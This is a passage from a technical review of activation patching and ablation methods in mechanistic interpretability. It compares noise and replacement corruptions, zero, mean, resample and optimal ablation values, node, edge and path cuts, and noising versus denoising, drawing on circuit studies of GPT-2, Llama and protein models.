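|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, replacement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit difference, noise | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability, replacement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability, noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| KL divergence, replacement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
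| KL divergence, noise | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With logit difference, the two corruptions disagree about only one head, so on IOI the choice between them matters less than the choice of which word to corrupt. With probability and KL divergence, noise made one head, 0.10, wrongly appear to harm performance. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name.

The disagreement was larger on Greater-Than, where the replacement changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01. With logit difference as the metric, both corruptions detected heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4. Noise missed 6.9 and 8.11, which earlier studies had found with more careful methods, and it flagged five heads that replacement did not.

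The choice between noise and replacement prompts also affects where GPT-2 XL appears to recall facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise and proposed that the model retrieves facts in its early-to-middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored the MLPs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but replacement gave no salient peak there. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

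The principle about differing activations could explain part of this gap. The paired subjects belong to the same category, so replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while noise can destroy that information too. Some of the peak may therefore come from layers that identify the subject's category before the model retrieves its city. Pairs from different categories would test this.

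Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, however. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on addition and subtraction, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

### Why noise can break the model

Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Variances of independent quantities add, so a noised embedding has about $1 + 3^2 = 10$ times the variance of a real one, and only a tenth of that comes from the actual word. The noised embedding is unlikely to resemble any word the model saw in training. Later components then receive inputs outside their normal range, and how they behave on these may have little to do with how they behave on text.

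On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name on average. After replacement they behaved normally, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign of disruption, but it is weak evidence because we should also expect divided attention on the ordinary "Sally" prompt, where nothing favours either name.

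The other measurement is more convincing. Restoring the value inputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after replacement, but only 49% after noise. In the noise case, something besides the missing information was apparently interfering with the name movers. Repeating this repair on "Sally" prompts would show how much of the shortfall is specific to noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement, with noise only where no matching word exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, however, that replacement requires a suitable partner for every clean prompt.

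### How much noise?

The researcher also has to choose the strength of the noise. For a fixed draw of very weak noise, doubling the strength roughly doubles every change in activation, so EAP ranks the edges in the same order. Stronger noise changes the activations non-linearly, which can change the ranking.

Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small and found that the circuits depended on the amplitude. The coefficient of variation of the circuits' Jaccard overlaps (the standard deviation divided by the mean) peaked near 0.2, so agreement between circuits was most uneven there relative to its average. Average agreement wasn't necessarily lowest at that amplitude, and the peak may be elsewhere in other models. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of amplitudes and reporting which parts of the circuit survive.

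They also compared corrupted activations with averages. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, EAP-IG found 16 edges with corrupted activations and 28 with averages. The overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, both runs returned the same 20 edges. Using a different type of counterfactual, as the corrupted alternative is usually called, therefore doesn't always mean finding a different mechanism.

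### Is there a neutral corruption?

Arguably, no corruption is neutral. An importance score measures the effect of moving an activation from its clean value to some other value, so it means nothing until the researcher specifies that other value. The explanation of why a model answers "Mary" rather than "John" can differ from the explanation of why it answers "Mary" rather than a random name. Noise also sets a comparison, but a less specific one. Mueller and colleagues accept that the choice matters and fix the corrupted partner of every prompt in their benchmark, so that competing methods at least use the same comparison.

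The benchmark's other tasks show how specific these questions can be. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", one corrupted prompt uses two random numbers, while another only changes 27 to 47. The second change raises the answer from 91 to 111 but keeps its last digit the same, so a component that only computes the last digit should disappear from that circuit. All seven corrupted versions keep the word "sum", so their circuits miss any component that only recognises the operation.

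In a multiple-choice question about the colour of salmon, changing "pink" to "yellow" throughout leaves D as the right answer and tests how the model reads the fact. Moving the right colour up one place changes the answer to C and tests how the model turns the matching option into a letter.

Some corruptions fit a given claim better than others. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how a model picks the next fact or rule in a chain of reasoning, uses corruptions that fit its question closely. It changes a fact's value or a rule's definition but keeps the prompt's format and length, so a change in the output has few other possible causes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, alters the word, the target letter or both. It keeps only pairs in which the corruption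 lowers the model's score by more than 0.5. This filter removes pairs with little signal, but it also limits the explanation to prompts on which the corruption works.

*CircuitKIT* builds a similar rule into software. It provides three kinds of corruption that change the answer, for finding circuits, and two that preserve it, for testing whether a finished circuit withstands superficial changes. Its loader warns users who try to find a circuit with a paraphrase or an added distraction. The warning is sensible for paraphrases but too strict as a general rule. Swapping the first two names in the IOI prompt reverses the position signal but keeps "Mary" as the answer, and Wang and colleagues' results show how much that signal matters when a researcher patches only the heads that carry it.

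*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends narrow changes to the prompt for exploring, because they help to identify what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, it recommends a wide set of prompts that varies everything in the circuit. For IOI, a researcher could use the position and name swaps to work out what each head does, then test the whole circuit with three new names.

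The best evidence that some corruptions are better matched comes from a protein language model. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how ESM-3 fills in a hidden amino acid when the segment around it occurs twice. They corrupted the other copy of the segment by replacing every amino acid with a similar one, replacing half with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, or masking it completely. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits at any given faithfulness, and the larger circuits mostly contained the smaller ones.

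A circuit could be small because the corruption failed to reveal some of the components that matter. Replacing an amino acid with a similar one preserves the chemical properties they share, so components that respond only to those properties might not change and would be left out. Pomerants and colleagues tested for this by evaluating each circuit under the other corruptions. The small circuits stayed about as faithful as the larger ones, which suggests that the extra components were mostly unnecessary. Of the individual MLP neurons found with similar replacements, 83% were also found with shuffling, but the figure was only 74% for neurons linked to biological concepts, so the corruption may have somewhat influenced which neurons looked important.

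Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. That is a reasonable reading, but all four corruptions destroy the match between the two copies. The IOI corruptions remove different pieces of information, and the heads in the circuit change as well.

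## What difference does the replacement value make?

A researcher can replace a component's output with an activation from a corrupted prompt, zeros, an average or a specially trained constant. A component can be essential under one replacement value and useless under another, mostly because zeros delete information that is the same on every prompt, while the other values usually keep it.

### Four ways to fill the gap

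We can split a component's output on prompt $x$ into two parts,

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average output over some set of prompts $D$ and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation on this prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero and mean ablation, and it works for other values too.

| Ablation | Replacement | What happens to $\mu$ | What happens to $\delta(x)$ |
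|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Deleted | Deleted |
| Mean | $\mu$ | Kept | Deleted |
| Resample | $A(x') = \mu + \delta(x')$ | Kept | Swapped for another prompt's deviation |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | Swapped for the least harmful constant | Deleted |

Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Its constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\; L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big),$$

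where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when the component outputs $a$ whatever the prompt, and the loss $L$ is the KL divergence between them. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

For resample ablation, most circuit studies take $x'$ to be the matched corrupted prompt. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation, and use "resample" when $x'$ is a prompt drawn at random from the same task.

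Three made-up components, each of which outputs a single number, show how the replacement values differ. The loss here is the squared change in the model's output, averaged over prompts. Resampling takes the replacement value from a random prompt.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 2, which the model adds to its answer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and the model uses only the square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
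| Outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and the model copies it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the third component carries information about the prompt that affects the model's answer. Zero ablation makes all three components look important. Mean ablation makes the first look unimportant but not the second, because it replaces the second's output with 0, the average of +1 and −1, which that component never outputs. Resampling makes both look unimportant, but it doubles the loss for the third because it inserts the opposite signal half the time.

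### An edge that carries only position

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a model with a known circuit, a tiny Tracr transformer whose weights are compiled from a short program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. That leaves the edges between the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. The edge that runs directly from the input to the second head carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

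Suppose a researcher replaces this edge's activation with the one from "z, w, w, y, x". The characters change but the positions stay the same, so the head still receives all the information it uses and the output doesn't change. The edge is therefore unnecessary under resample ablation. Replacing the activation with zeros erases the positions too, which makes the edge necessary.

Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit that is correct under zero ablation as their reference. They compared it with the results of ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and a gradient-based method called Head Importance Scoring, all of which resample activations or approximate resampling. All three methods looked imperfect. Miller and colleagues repeated the test after changing the last two methods to cut edges instead of whole components. The methods still made errors against the zero-ablation reference, but all three scored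 perfectly against the reference that is correct under resampling. The same thing happened with a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

The methods had been right to leave the edge out, given the ablation they used. This kind of mismatch is much harder to notice in a trained model, because nobody can look up the correct circuit in a program. A low overlap with a hand-made circuit may mean only that the people who made the circuit used a different replacement value.

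### Twelve neurons that barely change

A trained model can also depend on constant information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two answer options, A and B. The answer margin was the logit difference between the right and wrong letters.

Yavuz zeroed every MLP neuron in two layers, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz then grouped the six neurons with the largest effects with six others that had high gradient estimates, and tried several replacement values for the whole group of 12.

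| Intervention | Fall in the answer margin |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same right letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other right letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Zeros in 12 random neurons instead | 0% |

The neurons' activations hardly vary from question to question. Their median size was 2.53, and their median deviation from the average over other questions was 0.12. Zeroing therefore changes a typical neuron's activation about 21 times as much as substituting another question's value. If the effect is roughly proportional to the size of this change, a substitution should shift the margin by about 1%, which fits the table.

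Several other results would normally count as evidence for the group, but we would also expect them if the neurons supplied a constant that the model needs whatever the question. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%. The same neuron was the strongest on all ten original questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options.

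The random-neuron control shows that zeroing the chosen neurons does more damage than zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers. It can't show whether the damage comes from losing information about Paris or from losing a constant value that later layers depend on. Substituting the neurons' values from other questions tests this directly, because it removes what is specific to the question and keeps the constant.

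Yavuz also selected neurons by zeroing them on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of The Lion King's main character. For those neurons, however, replacing their values with ones from other questions did about as much damage as zeroing them.

The capital-city result is from ten questions and one small model. All the substituted values came from other capital questions, so the 12 neurons could still carry information that all these questions share, for example that the answer should be a letter. A researcher who wants to explain that part of the behaviour should keep these neurons in the circuit.

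Zeros don't always make a circuit look worse, however. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, kept eight components at one position of a GPT-2-sized model and zeroed all the other MLP neurons and attention channels there, and the model still predicted the same token. Oskin also found that the contributions against a predicted token are typically several times larger than the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing removes these opposing contributions, which may be part of the reason eight components were enough. Replacing the other components with their averages would have kept the constant part of the opposition.

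### Averages against single prompts

The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from mean ablation. For each sentence template, Wang and colleagues averaged each activation over about seven of their three-name prompts. The circuit's scores were systematically lower when Miller and colleagues replaced the averages with activations from single three-name prompts. The difference was statistically significant when they cut whole components ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not when they cut edges. The score under mean ablation also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average.

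These two results fit together, because resampling is the same as averaging over one prompt. If a component's output has variance $\sigma^2$ across independent prompts, an average over $n$ of them differs from the long-run average by a random error with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With seven prompts, a seventh of the variance remains. This error carries information about particular names, which may affect the rest of the model. The 87% therefore depends partly on the number of prompts, and a larger sample would have given the same circuit a higher score.

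The gap was much wider for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. The possible answers are football, basketball and baseball, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model with averages, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected without information about the athlete. With resampling it was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from another sport and the model answered with that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The researchers who found it wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit, so this result doesn't refute them.

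A circuit found with one replacement value can also fail completely when tested with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses corrupted activations throughout, but also retests some Docstring circuits with averages. In the retest, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both had an accuracy of 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still had 0.92. The paper attributes this to circuits becoming more sensitive to the replacement value as the share of ablated edges grows. This is plausible because each replacement can introduce some error, and a small circuit in a large model leaves tens of thousands of edges to replace.

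Some conclusions hold whatever the replacement value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, they found that removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Their conclusions were the same when they used averages instead of zeros. Both ablations in each comparison used the same value, so any general damage from that value would have affected both.

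*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads to find the backup heads of the IOI circuit. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 is about chance. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with averages. The paper's own ranking, which measures heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement values. Backup heads matter mainly when the regular name movers are missing, so ablating heads one at a time is the wrong way to find them, whichever replacement value is used.

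### The case for the optimal constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. Replacing the component's value can lower performance by deleting information that the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the drop caused by deletion is relevant to their question.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and uses only one component to distinguish them. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, which makes the KL divergence $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the component instead carries the other input's activation, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

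The optimal constant keeps spoofing as low as possible for any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. The proof is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component always outputs $a$. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, as it is when resampling from a random prompt, its average loss is $\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)]$. An average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes, so

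$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_a[g(a)].$$

Zeros and means are also constants, so they can't do better than $a^*$ either. Matched corrupted prompts could do better, because they share most of their words with the clean prompt and so give the model some information about it.

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI:

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
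|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample, random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The correlation of 0.590 means that replacing components with zeros often gives a quite different ranking from using matched prompts. The optimal constant gives the ranking closest to the one from matched prompts. These two methods also give similar losses for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high with matched prompts, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap.

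The replacement value matters for complete circuits as well. Li and Janson used their own mask-learning method to search for the best IOI circuits under each ablation. At 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random prompts. ACDC and EAP can't search with optimal constants, because the best constants change with every candidate circuit and would need retraining for each one. Mask learning can train the constants and the masks together.

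A lower loss doesn't prove that a measure is more accurate, especially when the method picks its constants to lower the loss. Li and Janson therefore offer a second argument, based on hand-made circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit they found of the same size had a loss 29% below the hand-made circuit's on IOI and 42% below on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made ones had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. If the hand-made circuits contain the important parts, the other ablations seem to add loss that has little to do with missing parts. But people chose those parts using particular ablations, so this is weaker evidence than a known circuit would be.

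Trained constants could also make a circuit work in a way the model never does. Li and Janson tested for this with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. On IOI, these had a loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.18 for an optimised circuit, so the constants can't turn just any subgraph into a working circuit. The test doesn't rule out that the constants activate a second pathway that could do the task but normally doesn't. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility, though they think a model is unlikely to have many unused mechanisms for a complex task.

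### Is there a right value?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit because "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They recommend replacing activations with zeros if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and with averages if the circuit should explain only which name the model outputs.

The distinction is worth drawing, but it doesn't require zeros. An average over IOI prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, while an average over ordinary text would mostly remove it. A researcher can therefore ask either question by choosing which text to average over, and avoid giving the model zeros it may never normally encounter.

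*Thinking Sparks!* does use zeros as the replacement value, because in preliminary experiments, replacing with the averages its researchers could feasibly compute often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Zeroing can show little more than that the model needs the heads in some way, and the paper treats a large effect only as evidence of that.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a more precise reason to distrust zeros. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. Suppose a neuron outputs $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the neuron's output with $v$ then gives it a "dose" of

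$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, −1 gives it the output it has on the partner statement, and 0 removes the difference between the two. Suppose the neuron outputs 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one. This pushes the neuron towards "false" on both statements, four times as far from the midpoint as its normal output on the false statement, rather than removing its signal.

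Averages are better, but they are neutral only across the whole set of prompts. If the overall average is 4.2, the true statement in this pair gets a dose of 0.2, which is close to neutral. In a pair with outputs of 4.1 and 3.9, the same average gives the true statement a dose of 2, twice its normal signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 later units they tested reacted roughly in proportion to the dose, so uneven doses can make those units appear to compensate for the loss. The optimal constant has the same limitation, since no single number can be the midpoint of every pair. The main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, though seven heads in the IOI circuit behaved similarly.

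The researcher has to choose which information to remove, and Miller and colleagues are right that this choice can't be reduced to a formula. The replacement should then do as little other damage as possible, so the optimal constant is the best default when the search method can train it. Its effect still depends on how the researcher defines a constant. In their single-component experiments, Li and Janson train a separate constant for each token position, which in the compiled model would preserve the positions and make the edge from the input to the head unnecessary. In their circuit experiments they train one constant for all positions, which would erase the positions and make that edge necessary.

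## Does it matter whether whole components, single connections or token positions are cut?

To test an attention head, a researcher can replace its entire output, only the output that goes to one later component, or only the output at one token position. These cuts remove different amounts of computation, and the hand-made IOI circuit can score above 100% or below 0% depending on which one is used.

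### Nodes, edges and paths

Node ablation cuts a whole component, and edge ablation cuts a single connection between two components. Path ablation is narrower still and cuts only the signal that follows one route through several components. Suppose head A feeds head B, and B feeds both head C and the model's output. Cutting the edge from A to B changes what B sends to both C and the output. To cut only the path from A through B to C, the researcher computes B twice, once with A's normal output and once with a replacement for it, and gives the second result only to C.

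Path ablation quickly becomes computationally infeasible. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a signal can skip the attention heads or pass through one of 12, and can then skip the MLP or pass through it. There are therefore $13 \times 2 = 26$ routes per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, through the model's 12 layers.

Patching single connections, known as path patching, can distinguish mechanisms that patching whole components cannot. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes two such mechanisms. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B boosts or cancels A's signal. Path patching can detect the direct connection from A to the output, which exists only in the second.

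The word "path" is ambiguous in this literature. Wang and colleagues called their search method path patching, but they patched one connection at a time and treated the MLPs as part of the connections between heads. Miller and colleagues classify this as edge ablation.

### Six choices

Miller and colleagues define an ablation experiment by six choices:

1. the level of detail, such as layers, heads or neurons
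2. the kind of cut (node, edge or path)
3. the replacement value
4. the token positions
5. the direction, which means damaging a clean run or repairing a corrupted one
6. the set to change, which is either the circuit or everything outside it

The table shows how the seven earlier studies in the comparison differ on these choices. If a study used different cuts to find a circuit and to test it, the table lists the ones used for testing.

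| Study | Parts | Cut | Inserted values | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean | All | Repair the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean | Specific | Repair the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Nodes | Average | Specific | Damage the rest |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted | All | Damage the rest |
| Docstring | Heads | Nodes | Clean | All | Repair the circuit |
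| Greater-Than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted | All | Damage the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted | Specific | Damage the rest |

Repairing the circuit is a less strict test than damaging the rest of the model, though both measure how closely the output matches the full model's. When a researcher inserts clean activations for the circuit's components into a corrupted run, the clean signal can also travel from those components along edges outside the circuit. Damaging every outside edge in a clean run confines the clean signal to the circuit.

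### What happens to the 87%

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. An S-inhibition head, for instance, belongs to the circuit only at the last word of the prompt. But they cut whole heads in the test that gave 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated the test by cutting either whole heads or single edges, with and without distinguishing token positions, and with two replacement values.

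Cutting edges gave substantially higher scores than cutting nodes, and ignoring token positions consistently lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave the circuit a score above 100%, and others gave it one below 0%. Cutting edges at the specified positions, which best matches the circuit's definition, gave a median score well above 100%.

That means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, so it isn't a better result than 87%. Node cuts leave every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including connections that the circuit doesn't list. The score rises when these unlisted connections are cut too, so some of them probably lower the logit difference in the full model.

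The Docstring circuit is also defined by edges and positions, and its discoverers also tested it with whole heads at all positions. In this case, testing only the specified positions gave low scores. Miller and colleagues infer that the heads contribute significantly at positions the circuit leaves out. The error from the wrong cut can therefore go either way, so we can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

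Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by cutting edges, and a circuit defined at specific token positions by cutting at those positions. Once the researcher has stated what the circuit consists of, the choice of what to cut has a right answer, unlike the choice of replacement value.

### One decision for all positions

Most automatic methods give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. An edge that scores 8 at one word and −8 at another totals 0, so the method drops it. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten words totals 10, so it ranks above an edge that scores 8 at one word and 0 elsewhere.

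To see how often scores cancel, they used EAP to rank GPT-2 small's edges on IOI in two ways, adding up the scores across positions either before or after taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.71), compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different samples of prompts. A similar test for the second problem, which compared each edge's total score with its largest score at any position, gave a difference of 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between prompt samples. Pooling positions therefore changes a noticeable minority of the most important edges.

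Haklay and colleagues then extended EAP to score every edge separately at each position, including the connections through which a head reads from earlier words. On Greater-Than, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as ordinary EAP circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction occurs because a position-specific circuit can include an edge at the one word where it matters in a 12-word prompt, while a pooled circuit has to include it at all 12.

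Cutting at separate token positions requires the positions to line up across prompts. "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" don't line up, because the third word is "lasted" in one and "Plague" in the other. Haklay and colleagues solved this by dividing prompts into labelled spans, with "war" and "Black Plague" both labelled as the subject, and had a language model propose the divisions. How prompts are divided also affects the circuit. On Greater-Than, the language model at first put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits found this way were less faithful than those found with a human-designed division. When it also received information about which tokens mattered to GPT-2, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed division did, and the gap in faithfulness disappeared.

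### Keeping every outgoing edge

Source-level evaluation can test a much larger circuit than the one a researcher found, because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level testing in five Pythia models, a family of open language models, on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They ran ACDC under five conditions that differed in how common the words were, then tested the core, meaning the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions. The core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. Source-level accuracy was higher by 0.22 in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and by 0.85 in the largest, with 1.4 billion. In the largest model, a core that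 almost always failed on its own appeared to do the task nearly perfectly when tested at source level.

We can see why from the edge counts in GPT-2 small. The first layer's MLP has edges to 37 inputs in each of the 11 later layers and one to the final output, or 408 in total. If a circuit includes one of these, source-level evaluation keeps the other 407 as well. A circuit with one arbitrary outgoing edge from each of the model's 157 sources would contain only 0.5% of the edges, but source-level evaluation would restore all 32,491 and give the circuit a perfect score.

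Graph size alone doesn't explain why the inflation is so large in the largest model. The 410-million-parameter model also has 80,581 edges, but its core already had an edge-level accuracy of about 0.51, so inflation could add at most 0.49. The largest model's core lacks more of the edges it needs, so source-level evaluation can restore more of them.

In these models the extra edges help, while on IOI the connections that node cuts leave in place seem to lower the score. This may be partly due to the metrics, since accuracy can't rise above 1 but the logit difference can overshoot. A source-level score is still a fair test of whether certain *components* are enough, but it can't support a claim about the selected edges.

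### Damaging a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

The direction of patching can determine whether a component shows up. One example compares the two-copy model from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose output is "$A$ or $B$", with a version whose output is "$A$ and $B$". In both, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0.

| Experiment | Output of "$A$ or $B$" | Output of "$A$ and $B$" |
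|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Noising: clean run with $A$ set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising: corrupted run with $A$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The results for $B$ are the same. In the "or" model, noising one node has no effect because the other copy still works, while denoising either node restores the output. In the "and" model, noising either node breaks the output, while denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Noising therefore finds both nodes in the "and" model and neither in the "or" model, and denoising does the reverse.

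The result also depends on which input is labelled "clean" and which "corrupted". If a researcher calls 0 the clean input instead, noising $A$ in the "or" model means setting it to 1, which changes the output. When both prompts have a proper answer, as in IOI with the repeated name swapped, the choice of clean prompt is partly arbitrary, and swapping the labels turns a noising experiment into a denoising one.

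Denoising also exposes the flaw in a circuit that keeps only $B$. Setting $A$ to 1 has no effect in that circuit, but it makes the full "or" model output 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that only the circuit with both nodes has no errors if a test includes these single-node interventions as well as ordinary faithfulness.

Redundancy in real models is usually only partial. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, earlier work found that backup components make up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so noising still reveals the remaining 30%.

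Denoising can also miss a component when several work in sequence. The same guide describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes the information the head copied. Denoising only the head has no effect. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore miss the head, while noising finds both the head and the neuron.

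Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these structures in GPT-2 small. They ran discovery methods with noising and with denoising, at about the same circuit size. They labelled edges found only by noising "and", edges found only by denoising "or", and edges found by both "adder", meaning that their effects add up. They then removed one or two edges into the same component on IOI. Removing one "or" edge did little, as we would expect from how they chose the labels. More informatively, removing two "and" edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two "adder" edges did much more than removing one. In the circuits that ACDC found, the "or" edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups.

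The labels depend on circuit size. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will contain "adder" edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and these will look like "and" edges.

Searching in both directions at once made circuits somewhat more consistent. With mask learning on IOI, two 1,000-edge circuits from different random seeds shared about 45 more edges on average than with noising alone. With ACDC, the gain was only about 11 edges. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and removing them from the model did more damage, so they had apparently captured more of the redundant parts. Even 45 edges is a modest gain for a circuit of 1,000, so missing "or" edges are unlikely to be the only reason that runs disagree.

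### Minimal at one level of detail

Researchers often want a circuit to be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues test for this by removing each node, either from the complete circuit or after removing some other nodes, and checking whether the circuit's performance changes. In a post written during the 2023–24 ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can fail this test and then pass it when the researcher describes the same model in more detail.

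In their example, node $A$ does the whole task. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs. If the researcher treats the two constant nodes as a single node $O$, its output is always 0, so removing it changes nothing and the circuit $\{A, O\}$ isn't minimal. But if the two nodes are listed separately, setting either one to zero shifts the sum by 1 and makes the answer wrong. Every node then appears necessary and the circuit passes the minimality test, even though $A$ alone would do just as well.

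This example needs zero ablation, since replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. Mean ablation would cause the same problem for two signals that vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel.

Moving from nodes to edges can have the same effect. Suppose a head sends its output to two later components, and the resulting effects on the answer cancel exactly. A search that removes whole heads will discard it. ACDC tests the two edges separately. Cutting either one changes the output, so ACDC keeps both if the change exceeds its threshold. Testing pairs of edges would show that these two can be cut together, but it would take 19,900 tests for a 200-edge circuit. Larger groups can cancel too, and a 200-edge circuit has $2^{200}$ subsets, which is too many to test.

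## How do thresholds, sparsity weights and search order shape the circuit?

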